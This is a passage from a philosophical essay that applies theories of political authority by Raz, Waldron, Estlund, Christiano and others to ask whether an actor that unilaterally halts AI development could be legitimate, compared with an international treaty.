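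Conditional and causal forecasts are easy to confuse in the case of a halt. Someone would probably impose one only after alarming events, when the danger was already high. Catastrophe might then be more likely in worlds with a halt than in worlds without one, even if every halt reduced the danger. A forecaster who correctly predicted this could mistakenly conclude that halts are harmful. The service test depends on the causal question, because the halting actor has to show that its subjects would do better by obeying. Nobody has a track record on that question, since nobody has ever halted AI.

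The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, experts will have another good reason to claim that they understand the pace of AI better than superforecasters do. A skeptic could accept that claim and still question its relevance to the chance that everyone dies.

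## The reply that authority depends on reasons, whatever people believe about them

Waldron's objection starts from people's beliefs about AI risk and about who judges it best. Raz's service test is whether people would in fact act better on their reasons by obeying, and it does not mention anybody's beliefs. A defender of Raz can say that the answer stays the same however many people dispute it. The defender can add that if fair procedure matters as much as Waldron thinks, it is one of the reasons the test already counts. Both replies help Raz more than they help the halting actor.

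### Truth and agreement

Suppose a landlord sincerely thinks that carbon monoxide alarms are a waste of money. He has read about false alarms, none of his tenants has ever fallen ill, and nobody can persuade him otherwise. The local council requires an alarm in every flat with a gas boiler. If the council understands the danger better than he does, his tenants are safer when he obeys, and he has reason to keep them safe whatever he thinks of alarms. It would be odd if his doubts released him from the rule, since landlords who doubt the danger need the rule most.

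Raz applies the same reasoning to whole societies. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, notes that on Raz's view an authority can be legitimate even when most people reject its claim, because "it is the truth or soundness of the decisions which counts ultimately". Raz treats reasons as facts, so a person can have a reason without believing it. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, quotes a 1998 essay in which Raz calls citizens who object to their government on principle, such as Nazis and religious extremists, "the people we need a government to control". Raz does not think their dissent limits the government's authority.

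Raz also does not think that rulers need a special bond with the people they rule. His more moderate critics say that political authority requires one, so he considers whether consent or membership of a community might supply it. But he gives consent only a small role. According to Kirby, Raz thinks that consent can express trust in a government that is already legitimate, or make a government legitimate when it would otherwise fall just short. Since nobody chose the halting actor, its authority is easier to defend if consent matters this little.

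If more powerful AI would probably kill everyone, and the halt would prevent this, the skeptics are in the landlord's position. They would be mistaken, even if their mistake was reasonable and involved no obvious error, and their reasons to stay alive do not depend on their forecasts.

The halting actor's own beliefs count for just as little. Raz calls honest belief "merely a necessary means to the goal", and grants authority only to someone whose honest beliefs are, in the long run, a reliable guide to the right course. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, borrows a related point from the philosopher Ulrike Heuer, that a false belief can explain what someone did, and may excuse it, but cannot justify it. If the danger was small all along, the actor that closed the world's laboratories never had authority over them, even if it sincerely feared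 for humanity.

Under this reply, the halting actor has authority if it is right about the danger and about the halt. An accelerationist who forces development forward can make the same kind of conditional claim. Waldron's complaint still applies, because people who disagree about the answer cannot follow an instruction to obey whoever is right. A developer ordered to stop wants to know whether she has a duty to obey, and it does not help her much to hear that she does if the sender is right.

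### Whether people must be able to tell who has authority

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz came to hold that a person or body can have authority only if its subjects can know that it passes the service test and meets the independence condition. People use an authority to act better on their reasons, and they can do this reliably only if they can tell who has authority.

Suppose two actors issue orders about AI. One gives the right order 90% of the time and the other 30%, while a government relying on its own judgement would be right 65% of the time. If the government can tell the two actors apart, it should obey the better one. If it can't, and picks one at random, it will be right 60% of the time on average, which is worse than deciding alone. One actor is the better judge in both cases, but that doesn't help a government that can't tell which one it is.

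Kirby points out that people can also conform to their reasons without any belief about who is legitimate, for instance because they fear punishment. Developers facing the halting actor would know whose orders to follow, since only one actor could destroy their data centers, and if the halt served them, fear would make them do what they had reason to do. Reliability alone therefore doesn't explain why Raz needs the condition. Kirby explains it by another of Raz's claims, that a person who obeys an authority keeps her "ultimate self-reliance" because her own judgement directs her to obey it.

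But if self-reliance is the point, Raz cannot also hold that the government has authority over the extremists. Some of them will never see it as legitimate, even after long reflection, because they have false beliefs about what is good. Kirby concludes that Raz must choose whether authority requires that subjects be able to recognise it. If it does, people can be under authority and still act on their own judgement, but a government has no authority over committed dissenters. If it doesn't, a government can have authority over them, but they no longer act on their own judgement when they obey.

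Raz can soften the choice in two ways. One is to say that people don't need to hold the belief already, as long as they would reach it by inquiring as thoroughly as the matter's importance warrants. This seems right about a laboratory director who has never looked at the evidence, since her ignorance is no excuse. Kirby replies that it works in general only if inquiry resolves deep disagreements, and that long inquiry into questions such as abortion and animal rights has only entrenched them. If inquiry did resolve them, a government could appeal to reasons that everyone accepted, and would not need a theory of its authority over people who reject those reasons.

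Raz's other reply is that people of "normal capacities" can in principle understand any justified principle. Kirby asks what "normal" means. If it means average, a government that is right loses its authority whenever most people are wrong, which Raz does not want. If it means able to see the truth on the matter in question, the requirement is empty, because it could be met even if no actual subject had that ability. Suppose that Robert Nozick's libertarian theory of the state was true, and that John Rawls studied it carefully and still could not accept it. One could say that Rawls would have accepted it if he had started with different beliefs. Kirby answers that this condition is too easy to meet, since even his dog would have accepted the theory if it had been a libertarian philosopher.

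The dispute about AI risk challenges both answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, in which neither group changed its views much, came close to the kind of inquiry that Raz has in mind. A pessimist could say that the skeptical forecasters were able in principle to see the danger, but a skeptic could equally say that the pessimists were able in principle to see that there was none.

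Someone can know who is right even when competent people disagree. Engineers at the leading laboratory, for instance, might know that a system is dangerous from tests that nobody outside has seen. But Raz's condition concerns what the subjects can know, and skeptics cannot assess evidence that is kept private. If the halting actor published its results and let its critics repeat the tests, a skeptic who still refused to look would resemble the landlord. If able people had studied all the results and still disagreed, their disagreement would be good evidence, though not proof, that the actor's subjects could not yet tell whether the actor was right.

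Placani doubts that people could apply the condition even then. To check whether an authority helps them conform to what she calls, following Raz, "right reason", they need some idea of what right reason requires. Raz never fully explains this, and people will draw different conceptions of it from their own values and traditions. Her main example, a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina, is an easy case because the members broadly agree about what a well-run marina is and can judge the board by its results. People who disagree about whether future generations count have no such shared standard for judging a halt. They could agree about everything that happened over ten years and still disagree about whether the halting actor had served them.

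Her other doubts do not depend on disagreement. She notes that Raz admits it may be impossible to compare the value of deciding for oneself with the value of deciding well, which would leave it undetermined whether a person is under an authority at all. A government with strong reasons both to run its own affairs and to join a halt could be in that position even if it accepted all the pessimists' claims. She also argues that when an authority passes the service test, people have reason to act as if it were legitimate, but not to believe that it is. This objection seems weaker, because if passing the test is what makes an authority legitimate, someone who knows that it passes has reason to believe that it is legitimate.

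If Raz keeps the condition, the halting actor can still claim authority over some people. Consider a laboratory director who shares the halting actor's estimate of the danger, trusts it not to abuse its power, and goes on building only because her rivals would overtake her. She can see that she would do better by obeying, so on Raz's theory she may have a duty to obey. A skeptic who has studied the evidence carefully can't see this, and so has no such duty. The halting actor would then have authority over developers who already want someone to stop them, but not over people who think it is wrong.

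If Raz drops the condition, a halting actor that is right has authority over both. Kirby suggests a principled case for dropping it. Raz says people value their own judgement mainly because its purpose is to help them act on good reasons, so letting a failure of judgement prevent them from doing so could be a mistake. But Raz would then have to accept that legitimate authority can require people to act against their considered judgement, which Kirby thinks he has never been comfortable saying.

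Kirby also finds a compromise in a passage of *The Morality of Freedom* where Raz says that a government's power can properly extend to people who do not accept its authority. On this reading, a government has authority over those who can recognise it and may use justified force on the rest, much as a private person may sometimes force others to respect their moral duties. This conflicts with our usual view that the state punishes criminals for breaking the law, because if dissenters are not under the law's authority, the state may restrain them but cannot punish them for disobeying it.

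The halting actor would be in the same position. It could disable a skeptic's computers to prevent a disaster, but it could not punish her for ignoring its order or tell her what to build next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this liberty to use force from the power to impose duties. Raz also explains a government's power over dissenters partly by everyone else's willingness to carry out its instructions. Police officers and clerks generally accept the authority they enforce. An actor that enforced a halt with AI systems might need very few such people, so its power would be little evidence that anyone accepted its authority.

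### Whether the test already counts fairness

Defenders of Raz can also try to fit Waldron's point into the service test. If people have reason to want a fair process for decisions that affect them all, the test should count that reason along with the others. An order that protects people but ignores their claim to a say in the decision then serves them less well than it seems to.

This makes fairness something to weigh. In the worked example above, where 100 points represented the death of everyone alive, a short halt came out ahead by 3 points at a 20% chance of catastrophe, so it would fail if the unfairness of imposing it counted for more than 3 points. At the pessimist's 95%, the unfairness would have to count for more than 40.5 points. A convinced pessimist could therefore admit that a halt was very unfair and still say that it passed the test.

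Hershovitz rejects the whole strategy because it makes the test empty. Suppose only consent makes a government legitimate. A defender of Raz could say that people have reason to obey only governments they have consented to, and that the service test therefore requires consent. The defender could argue the same way for royal descent if that were the source of legitimacy. A test that agrees with whichever theory of legitimacy is true does not compete with any of them, and it gives no reason to prefer Raz's theory.

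Hershovitz also thinks that Raz does not understand his own test as counting reasons about how to decide. Raz treats the choice of a career as an exception to the test, because people should choose their own careers even if the government would choose better. If the test already counted such reasons, he would not need the exception. The test concerns reasons on the matter that an order is about, so an order about prescription drugs has to improve people's decisions about drugs. If it also had to reflect the right way of making those decisions, people would need a second theory to tell them what the right way was.

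On this reading, a halting actor could pass the test by being right about the dangers and benefits of AI, however it came to give its order. Hershovitz denies that this would make it legitimate. He does not care whether his doctor reads the medical literature herself or asks a specialist, so long as the treatment is good, and he feels the same about his guitar teacher's methods. But people care how governments decide. They think less of a government whose elections are corrupt or whose minorities have no voice, even when its laws are good, and they put up with a well-run undemocratic government only when they see no chance of reform. Passing the service test is therefore not enough for political legitimacy.

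Hershovitz thinks it is not necessary either. A football team can commit its members to a tournament, and a married couple can decide together where to live. Citizens can likewise bind themselves to a law that is not the best available, because "making decisions together can be more important than getting them right". Raz asks what gives some people the right to rule others, but Hershovitz replies that a good democracy has no separate group of rulers. He admits that it is hard to say how far citizens who lose a vote have bound themselves, and he claims only to have made his view plausible. Raz himself allows that the value of participation may justify somewhat worse decisions, so they disagree partly about how much worse the decisions can be.

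The halting actor fits Raz's question because it is one group giving orders to everybody else. If Hershovitz is right, it lacks political authority even when its order is correct. But he adds that a fair procedure which kept producing disasters might undermine the values that led people to want it, and that democracy may sometimes be "a luxury too expensive to afford". That remark helps the pessimist only by implying that a fair procedure can lose its authority, and anyone else claiming that authority would still have to show that it had passed to them.

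Rondel reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He argues that if democracies had authority only because they decide well, their authority would be insecure, because they often decide badly. He quotes Estlund's observation that voters can easily do worse than a coin toss when they share a prejudice such as racism. Rondel infers that democratic authority must also come from the moral quality of the procedure. A follower of Raz could agree that democracies often decide badly but infer that they have less authority than people suppose. If the public turned out to be systematically wrong about AI, Rondel and the follower of Raz would disagree about whether its vote bound anyone, and further evidence about the quality of voters' decisions would not settle their disagreement.

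### Decisions and the results of obeying them

Some defenders of Raz think his democratic critics have confused the decision a procedure produces with the effects of people treating that decision as binding. The service test is about those effects, so it can support obeying a wrong decision.

Suppose two neighbours take a dispute over a strip of land to an arbitrator. She hears both fairly but mistakenly gives the land to the one with the slightly weaker claim. Both neighbours may still do better by accepting her decision, because each has reason to end the quarrel without simply imposing his own view on the other, and a fair hearing lets them do that. A parliament could have authority in the same way, as an arbitrator among citizens who disagree.

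This seems a better answer to Hershovitz than the earlier one because it starts from a reason the neighbours had before they met an arbitrator, which is to settle things decently with someone who disagrees. It doesn't add a reason to obey fair procedures whenever the theory needs one. Hershovitz could object that the test was supposed to be about the land and is now about the quarrel. In politics, however, the quarrel is usually part of what people have to decide.

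The answer does not help the halting actor, because that actor is a party to the dispute. A neighbour who wins a fight over a boundary and then announces where it runs has not arbitrated, even if he puts it in the right place. While it lasted, the halt would end the dispute about whether to build more powerful AI, but by imposing one side's view on the others.

Marmor (2003), in *Authority, Equality and Democracy*, keeps Raz's test but adds to it. He thinks political legitimacy depends on the fairness of the process behind a decision as well as on the decision's soundness, which the test measures. In his example, a father books a skiing holiday with his teenage daughter without asking her. He is right that she will enjoy it and learn something useful, but she can fairly complain that he should have consulted her. Marmor also describes a patient who has good reason to choose the best available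 surgeon for a painful operation, but also good reason to be appalled that the surgeon enjoys causing the pain.

On this view, people can have strong reason to follow a decision that is not fully legitimate. Marmor says that it would normally be irrational to refuse a sound decision only because the process was unfair, though people might disobey in protest. If a halt really is necessary, then, laboratories should close, though their owners would still have a just complaint. He suggests, more tentatively, that fairness may also affect people's reasons to follow a decision when it is wrong. If so, voters might have reason to go along with a mistaken treaty they helped make, but the actor imposing the halt could not ask anyone to do the same if the danger proved imaginary.

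Marmor derives the requirement of fairness from respect for people's autonomy. He argues that citizens' autonomy deserves equal respect in politics, even though some people reason better than others, because citizens have equal rights. Most of the people the halting actor commands are not its fellow citizens, but an actor that claims authority over the whole world can hardly deny them a say because they are foreigners. Marmor also sees a difficulty that equal citizenship does not remove. Autonomy matters most where choosing for oneself is more important than choosing correctly, but in much of politics, and surely in preventing a catastrophe, choosing correctly seems more important.

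*The Authority of Law in the Circumstances of Politics* (2007) sides with Raz and concludes that his account can explain why laws bind people who disagree about what reason requires. It gives fairness a smaller role than Marmor does, letting fair procedures choose only among morally acceptable options. An arbitrator who makes an unfair ruling in one case out of a hundred is still competent, and people can go on treating her rulings as binding. But a single ruling may be so unjust that it binds nobody, however good her record is. The article does not settle how unjust a ruling must be to lose its binding force. It also suggests that an agreement to follow a procedure binds people only if they have good reasons to agree, as Raz says of consent.

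This version of Raz's theory creates a dilemma for the halting actor. If both halting and continuing are morally acceptable, a procedure that people accept should choose between them, and the halting actor has bypassed it. If only halting is acceptable, developers already have decisive reason to stop, and the order adds only an assurance that everyone else will stop too.

That assurance could matter a great deal, because many developers would stop only if their rivals did. In a reply quoted in the 2007 article, Raz says that authorities can decide that a situation calls for coordination when people would act better on their reasons if an authority had that power. But this applies the service test to a new question, and a skeptic will have the same reasons as before to doubt that the halting actor passes it. She might still have reason to keep her laboratory closed. Raz allows that people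 with no duty to obey may do more harm than good by disobeying, and defying the halt could start a war or restart the race. She could have that reason even if the halting actor had no authority over her, because it would come from the consequences of defiance.

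## Disagreement about the procedure itself

The town that disagrees about fluoride can't vote until its residents know what kind of vote to hold. Some want the council to decide, since they elected it to deal with such questions. Others want a referendum, and some parents think only households with children should take part. Opponents of fluoride may say that adding anything to everyone's water should require a two-thirds majority. All these proposals have some claim to be fair. If residents favour fluoride by 55 to 45, the choice between a simple majority and two-thirds decides the result.

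Waldron tells people who disagree about the right answer to rely on a fair procedure. That advice is hard to follow if they disagree just as much about which procedure is fair, as governments do when they argue over whether a global decision on AI should give each country an equal vote or weight votes by population.

### Raz on rules that defeat themselves

If the town voted on which voting rule to use, it would need a rule for that vote too. Residents who expect to lose under a simple majority would object to choosing the rule by simple majority. The town could then vote on that question, and so on without end.

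Raz reaches a similar result without the endless series in his 1998 essay *Disagreement in politics*. He considers the proposal that a state should act only on principles that its citizens do not dispute. People usually use this proposal to argue for a small state, since citizens disagree less about punishing theft than about health care. But citizens also dispute whether the state should limit itself in this way, so the proposal rules out acting on the proposal itself. Raz calls such principles contingently self-defeating, because they would be consistent in a society where everybody accepted them.

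A supporter could rewrite the principle so that it exempts itself. That removes the contradiction, but Raz doubts there is a good reason for controversy to disqualify every principle except this one. He also thinks such principles don't account for how much a question matters to people. Some citizens, including Raz, would rather have the state decide certain moral questions, and risk a decision they think wrong, than have it avoid them.

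He makes the same complaint about Waldron. Waldron objects to giving the last word on rights to whichever institution would protect them best, because people disagree about how to identify it. But people also disagree about whether everyone has a right to take part in such decisions, so if disagreement counts against giving that institution the last word, it also counts against majority rule.

Raz also parodies Waldron's positive argument, that people who can think responsibly about other people's interests are fit to help decide what rights they themselves have. Raz says the same ability would qualify each of us to decide everyone's rights except our own, and that this might work better because nobody would judge their own case. He thinks both arguments are bad. He adds that a person who argues her case before a careful and impartial court has more influence on the result than she would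 as one of many voters. The owner of a laboratory facing closure might well prefer such a hearing to one vote among billions.

A critic of the halting actor therefore cannot justify preferring a treaty by saying that nobody may impose a decision about AI on grounds that others dispute, because that rule would rule out every option. Governments could not enforce a treaty, since accelerationists dispute the grounds for one. Nor could they decide to leave developers alone, since pessimists dispute the view that developers may expose everyone else to the danger.

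Raz thinks that respect for people who can reason requires a government to explain its policies, protect free speech and listen to objections, but not to stop acting on the truth whenever someone denies it. Many countries settled the limits of toleration through bloody struggles that ended when both sides were exhausted. Raz thinks that these settlements, which philosophers often dismiss as mere truces, can bind people if they stay within the limits of morality, even if a different settlement would have been equally acceptable. If a country is so divided that its people accept no common arrangement, he suggests that they may have a duty to help establish one by legitimate means.

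Raz was writing about single countries, but this part of his view gives a treaty an advantage. States have no established procedure for halting a technology everywhere, but they have a long-established practice of binding themselves by treaties they sign and ratify. The halting actor can't appeal to any comparable practice. If Raz's suggestion about divided countries also applies to the world, an actor with overwhelming power should use that power to help build a common procedure rather than to make one unnecessary.

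### Estlund's inconsistency argument

Estlund gives the problem a sharper form. In his 2000 essay he finds three claims in Waldron's book that cannot all be true.

1. Political power is legitimate only if it has a basis beyond reasonable objection.
2. No view about what fairness, justice or legitimacy requires is beyond reasonable objection.
3. A decision can have authority because a majority reached it through discussion and a fair vote.

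If legitimate power needs a basis beyond reasonable objection, and no such basis exists, then nobody has legitimate power. This conclusion, known as philosophical anarchism, contradicts Waldron's belief in the authority of majorities, because reasonable people can also object to the view that a fair vote confers authority.

Waldron's argument seems to depend on the first two claims, though he does not state them in these words. He says that judges may not impose a theory of justice that reasonable citizens reject, which assumes that reasonable rejection is enough to disqualify a theory. He also holds that every theory of justice is rejected by some reasonable citizens.

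A skeptic can tell the halting actor that its power has no basis she could not reasonably reject. She is right, but the same objection applies to the governments behind a treaty. A dying patient can object that they bargained away her chance of a cure, and a citizen of a dictatorship can object that nobody asked him. If one reasonable objection is always enough to defeat authority, the treaty has no more authority than the halting actor. Anyone who wants to reject the actor and keep the treaty has to deny either that one reasonable objection is always enough or that the treaty faces one.

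In 1999, Waldron proposed that the state may coerce reasonable objectors who have no duty to obey, which would weaken the first claim. Estlund answered that the state could then have enforced the best laws without any vote. He also thinks the reason for accepting the claim applies to force as much as to duty. He calls the claim an "anti-boss principle", meaning that nobody has authority over other people unless those people could reasonably accept it. A company would look very much like a laboratory's boss if it had no right to give the laboratory orders but was permitted to force it to do the same things.

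The police may be permitted to fine a driver for running a stop sign on an empty road, even if she did nothing wrong. Estlund does not deny that enforcement can be permitted where there is no duty to obey, but he thinks that both the duty and the permission need a justification that reasonable people can accept. Drivers can accept a rule that makes no exception for people who think the road is clear. Similarly, an inspector might be permitted to close a laboratory whose project was in fact harmless, if its owners could not reasonably reject the general rule. The halting actor would first have to show that the owners could not reasonably reject its rule.

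Waldron responds differently in his reply to Dworkin. Eisgruber reports that Waldron admits majority rule is not neutral between rival views of democracy. Waldron says that people choosing a procedure are in a "legitimacy-free zone", where they can only ask pragmatically what they can get away with. Eisgruber finds this needlessly depressing. There may be a best answer even if no answer is neutral, but people will have to defend a controversial answer on its merits. A legitimacy-free zone would also favor the halting actor, which can get away with more than anyone else.

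Estlund would give up the second claim. He thinks at least one account of legitimacy must be beyond reasonable objection, which means that some sane and decent people object to it unreasonably. He admits this can seem unseemly. But if only crazy or vicious objections could be dismissed, every account of legitimacy would be defeated, because each has critics who are neither, and anarchism would follow. Someone whose objection is "unreasonable" in his sense may be thoughtful and well informed.

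Waldron resists the idea that one account of fair procedure is beyond reasonable objection, because he fears that a court of experts could then claim to apply it better than the voters. Estlund replies that this does not follow, since people could still reasonably doubt that the court would apply it better. Similarly, everyone might have to accept that a decision about AI needs a fair process without having to accept that a particular company should run that process.

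This only partly helps the treaty. As Estlund notes, a principle cannot justify any actual power if every way of putting it into practice is open to reasonable objection. Governments could agree that a halt requires a fair process and still have no treaty that meets the requirement.

### Why not toss a coin?

If everyone must accept that authority comes from fair procedures, then a coin toss should have authority too, since, as Estlund points out, it is perfectly fair. A town that tossed a coin to decide whether to add fluoride to its water would not favour anyone. Waldron agrees that nobody would think this an appropriate way to make political decisions. Estlund infers that fairness cannot be what gives a vote its authority. If governments tossed a coin over whether to halt AI, pessimists and accelerationists would both be appalled, even though they would have exactly equal chances.

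Waldron answers that voting gives each person the greatest equal chance of deciding the outcome. With 101 voters, that chance is about 8%, compared with about 1% if one person's opinion is chosen at random.

The advantage depends heavily on treating the other votes as coin tosses. If each of the other 100 voters has a 60% chance of voting for fluoride, an even split, which would make one's vote decisive, has only a 1.03% chance, barely above the lottery's 0.99%. If each has a 70% chance, it falls to about 0.001%. If a voter has no idea how the others lean and regards every possible number of votes for fluoride, from 0 to 100, as equally likely, the chance of exactly 50 is 1 in 101, the same as in the lottery. Waldron's answer therefore works only where opinion is close to evenly divided.

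Even then, as Estlund objects, fairness does not explain why being decisive matters, since a coin toss gives everyone the same chance of being decisive, which is zero. Equal respect does not explain it either, because a coin toss insults nobody. And if being decisive were so important, small assemblies would be better than large ones, yet Waldron admires large ones. On the same assumptions, each member of a committee of three has a 50% chance of being decisive, while each member of an assembly of 1,001 has about a 2.5% chance. In a worldwide vote with five billion voters, it would be about 1 in 89,000.

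He could answer that a committee of three gives everyone outside it no chance, but an elected assembly also leaves most people outside. Eisgruber points out that the 535 members of the US Congress vote on bills for more than 260 million people, and that Aristotle considered elections aristocratic for this kind of reason. Aristotle thought a true democracy chose its officials by lot.

Estlund (2008) argues in *Democratic Authority* that a purely fair procedure is unaffected by any difference between people, including differences in what they want. A coin toss meets this standard, but a vote does not because its outcome depends on people's opinions. Anyone who prefers voting to tossing a coin must therefore value something besides fairness.

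Estlund's definition of fairness may seem too narrow, since many people would call it unfair to ignore what they think. Waldron says that a large assembly shows respect by airing a wide range of views. Estlund compares such an assembly to a dart contest. The members throw at a board with the options written on it, and the option with the most darts wins. Everyone has an equal opportunity to use their skill at darts, just as everyone in a debate has an equal opportunity to use their skill at persuasion. He thinks people prefer the debate because they expect arguments to have more to do with good reasons than darts do.

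This may underrate the value of being heard. A dying patient could want the people deciding on a halt to listen to her, even if she had no hope of changing their minds. But it would be strange if their listening alone gave her a duty to obey them.

### Procedures that tend to get things right

Estlund defends epistemic proceduralism, the view that a decision binds people because it came from a procedure that is acceptable to all reasonable points of view and tends to make good decisions. On this view, a decision can bind people even if it is wrong.

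His model is the jury. A jailer may not release a prisoner because he privately thinks the jury made a mistake, and a neighbour may not punish someone whom the jury acquitted. The verdict binds them even if it is wrong, but it would not if juries decided by tossing coins. It binds partly because evidence, cross-examination and discussion make juries better than chance at telling the guilty from the innocent.

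Estlund asks only that a citizen who lost a vote obey the result, whereas Rousseau thought that in a well-run assembly she should conclude that she had been mistaken. After a proper vote to halt AI, a laboratory director who still thought the danger was imaginary would have to stop her work, even though she might be correct.

Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he denies that this gives them authority. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" Expertise could justify someone's power only if it were acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the political experts are. Giving everyone an equal vote avoids this problem because it doesn't require ranking anyone as wiser than anyone else. Democracy can therefore be the best of the procedures that everyone must accept, even if a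 few wise people would govern better.

This seems the most useful reply to the halting actor so far, because it holds even if the actor estimates AI risk more accurately than any assembly would. The actor still lacks authority if its subjects can reasonably doubt that its estimates are more accurate.

Waldron thinks it is far-fetched to claim that a procedure tends to find the right answer when people disagree about what would count as right. Estlund replies that scientists are usually in this position. They cannot check a method's results against truths they already know, so they look for reasons to expect the method to work whatever the truth turns out to be. Discussion among people with different experience is likely to expose some mistakes, whichever side is making them.

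Raz makes a similar point about bias. People can know that a judge who owns shares in a company should not hear its case, even if they have no idea who should win. Similarly, a skeptic and a pessimist could agree that a company should not decide whether to close its own rivals. Raz warns that impartial outsiders are not always better, because they may not understand the people a decision affects. A panel of healthy officials, for example, might not appreciate what ten years of delay means to people who are sick.

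Epistemic proceduralism is weakest on whether a vote about AI would do better than chance. In Todd's comparison of forecasts, the general public was among the groups that most underestimated recent AI progress. If most voters shared a serious mistake about the danger, counting more of them would not help. Estlund does not rely on Condorcet's theorem, under which large groups of slightly competent voters are almost always right. He admits that voters may never meet the standard he sets, but denies that this refutes his view. He argues that unlikely behaviour can still be possible. For example, you could easily dance like a chicken in front of your boss, though you almost certainly never will. This is a fair defence of the standard, but a treaty that came from careless and ignorant voting would fail to meet it, and would then lack authority for the same reason as a coin toss.

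A procedure's tendency to get things right does not by itself explain why anyone must obey it. Estlund explains the duty to obey through what he calls normative consent. Suppose you have helped me a great deal lately, and now you need help cleaning your garage and ask me to work under your direction. If it would be wrong of me to refuse, he argues, then my refusal has no effect, and I have to follow your directions as if I had agreed. He thinks it would be similarly wrong for citizens to refuse consent to a good democracy.

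The halting actor could use this argument to claim that nobody may refuse consent to a halt that saves everyone. But a skeptic denies that the halt would save anyone, so she also denies that refusing would be wrong. On Estlund's view, the actor cannot answer her merely by claiming to know better. The argument better supports a treaty produced by a sound process, but only if the process was good enough that refusing to accept its results would be wrong.

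Estlund also limits the authority of a good procedure. A majority cannot bind anyone to a law that takes the vote away from women, or to one that punishes criminals by boiling them in oil, however properly it voted. He does not say exactly where the limits are. A ten-year halt with a vote on renewal would probably fall within them. A treaty that gave an enforcer power that no later vote could take back might not, because it would undermine future democratic decisions.

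### Equality that everyone can see

Thomas Christiano, who devised the example of George and the weapons factory, gives a different account of what a vote has that a coin toss lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places him among philosophers who think the highest kind of authority involves rulers and subjects recognising each other as free and equal. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argues that a society should treat its members as equals in a way they can all see.

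Like Waldron, he starts from disagreement about justice. People make mistakes about what justice requires, and their mistakes tend to favour the interests and ways of life they know best. If one group imposes its own idea of equality, everyone else has reason to suspect that the arrangement suits that group. Even if that suspicion is mistaken, they cannot see that the arrangement treats them as equals. They can see that an equal vote does, whatever they think about taxes or fluoride. Someone who loses a vote can still tell that her judgement counted as much as anyone else's. If she then disobeys, she puts her own judgement above her fellow citizens' and treats them as inferiors.

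This also answers the coin toss. A coin toss gives no one's judgement any weight, while a vote gives everyone's judgement equal weight. On Christiano's view, the halting actor does worse than either. Even if it weighed everyone's interests equally before ordering the halt, the people it commanded could not see that it had. Publishing its reasoning would help them check its forecasts, but the actor would still be deciding alone.

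The main objection is that people disagree about whether an equal vote treats them as equals. Eisgruber argues against Waldron that majority rule is only one of several disputed interpretations of equal respect, and the point applies to Christiano too. A member of a minority that loses every vote can see that officials count her ballot but that it never makes any difference. Another person may think that equality requires more votes for those with more at stake, such as people who would die during a halt.

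Christiano can reply that votes are easier to compare than lives. Anyone can check that each person had one vote, while it is very hard to check whether a law served everyone's interests equally. This is true, but a coin toss is even easier to check, so he also has to show that equality requires equal votes. Some thoughtful people will reject his reasons, and he will have to say, as Estlund does, that they cannot veto the result by objecting.

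Howard, in *The labors of justice*, discusses a more basic challenge from the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who asks why being denied a vote should insult people if they would be no worse off without one. A ruler might exclude them and still care about their interests as much as anyone's. Telling someone that she would probably vote for unjust laws is also not obviously insulting, especially when it is true. A halting actor could tell a reckless developer both that it cares about the developer's interests as much as anyone's and that the developer would probably vote for unjust laws.

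Howard answers that exclusion insults people by ignoring their duties. Everyone has a moral duty to help create and maintain just institutions, so a ruler who shuts people out tells them, falsely, that this work is none of their business. He develops the idea from Waldron's remark that he has a right to a say in how the state directs him to carry out his own duties. Howard applies the argument to people who share a state, but he thinks the duty extends to justice abroad, so the argument might also support a say in AI policy for people who have no government in common.

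Howard treats democracy as a default from which people may depart when that serves justice better, such as by letting a central bank's experts decide monetary policy. The halting actor would say that AI is another such case. Howard replies that people should generally make these exceptions democratically and be able to reverse them. Congress, for example, created the US Federal Reserve in 1913 and could abolish it. Howard rejects gangsters who appoint themselves guardians, even if they have real expertise and serve only temporarily.

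Governments could set up an AI agency as Congress set up the Federal Reserve, giving it the power to stop dangerous training runs and letting its members later take that power away. The halting actor, by contrast, has appointed itself, and nobody can dismiss it. To justify itself on Howard's terms, it would have to rely on his exception for "moral emergencies".

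## What a fair procedure for decisions about AI would require

Waldron never describes a fair way to decide about AI, but his account of majority decision implies five requirements.

1. *Inclusion.* The people whom the decision affects take part in it, in person or through representatives they chose.
2. *Equal weight.* Each person's view counts as much as anyone else's.
3. *Deliberation.* People can state their case, hear the other side and change their minds before anyone counts votes.
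4. *A common decision.* The result applies to everyone, including the people who proposed it.
5. *Repeal.* The losers may go on arguing, and can later reverse the decision by the same procedure.

The town's vote on fluoride can meet all five requirements. Every adult has one vote, both camps speak at a public meeting, everybody drinks the same water, and opponents can stand for the council next year.

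Waldron usually writes about the people who must obey a law, whereas this list includes everyone the decision affects. A few thousand developers would have to obey a halt, but patients waiting for cures and people at risk of a catastrophe have at least as much at stake. The wider rule needs a limit, because almost every decision affects somebody abroad. American interest rates affect borrowers in Mexico, but few people think Mexicans should vote on those rates. A sensible limit would require including people only when a decision could kill them or permanently change how they live.

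A common decision can still give one body a special role. Towns, for example, let police officers carry weapons that other residents may not. But the town assigns that role and can take it away. An actor that closed its rivals' laboratories and kept its own open would have assigned the role to itself.

### Deciding for the whole world

No world legislature exists. The United Nations General Assembly includes nearly every government, but on most matters it can only make recommendations. It also gives each country one vote, so a citizen of Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, has well over 100,000 times the voting weight of a citizen of India. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto them. Many of the governments in both bodies never won a free election.

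A treaty is the nearest substitute, and both the MIRI draft agreement and the halt that Barnett and Scher favour would rely on one. Each country would decide under its own constitution whether to join, and in most democracies elected representatives would have to approve. But a treaty binds only the countries that ratify it. If a country able to build superintelligence stays out, the halt doesn't apply to everyone. If the others force that country to comply, they impose a decision on people who had no part in it.

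The treaty's members could offer a reluctant country a share of the benefits of safer AI and a seat on the body that runs the halt, but its government might refuse any offer. Even then, a treaty among a hundred countries would be much fairer than one company's decree, because its members would have argued the matter in public and stopped their own laboratories first. But on Waldron's account, a country that refused to join would have no duty to obey it.

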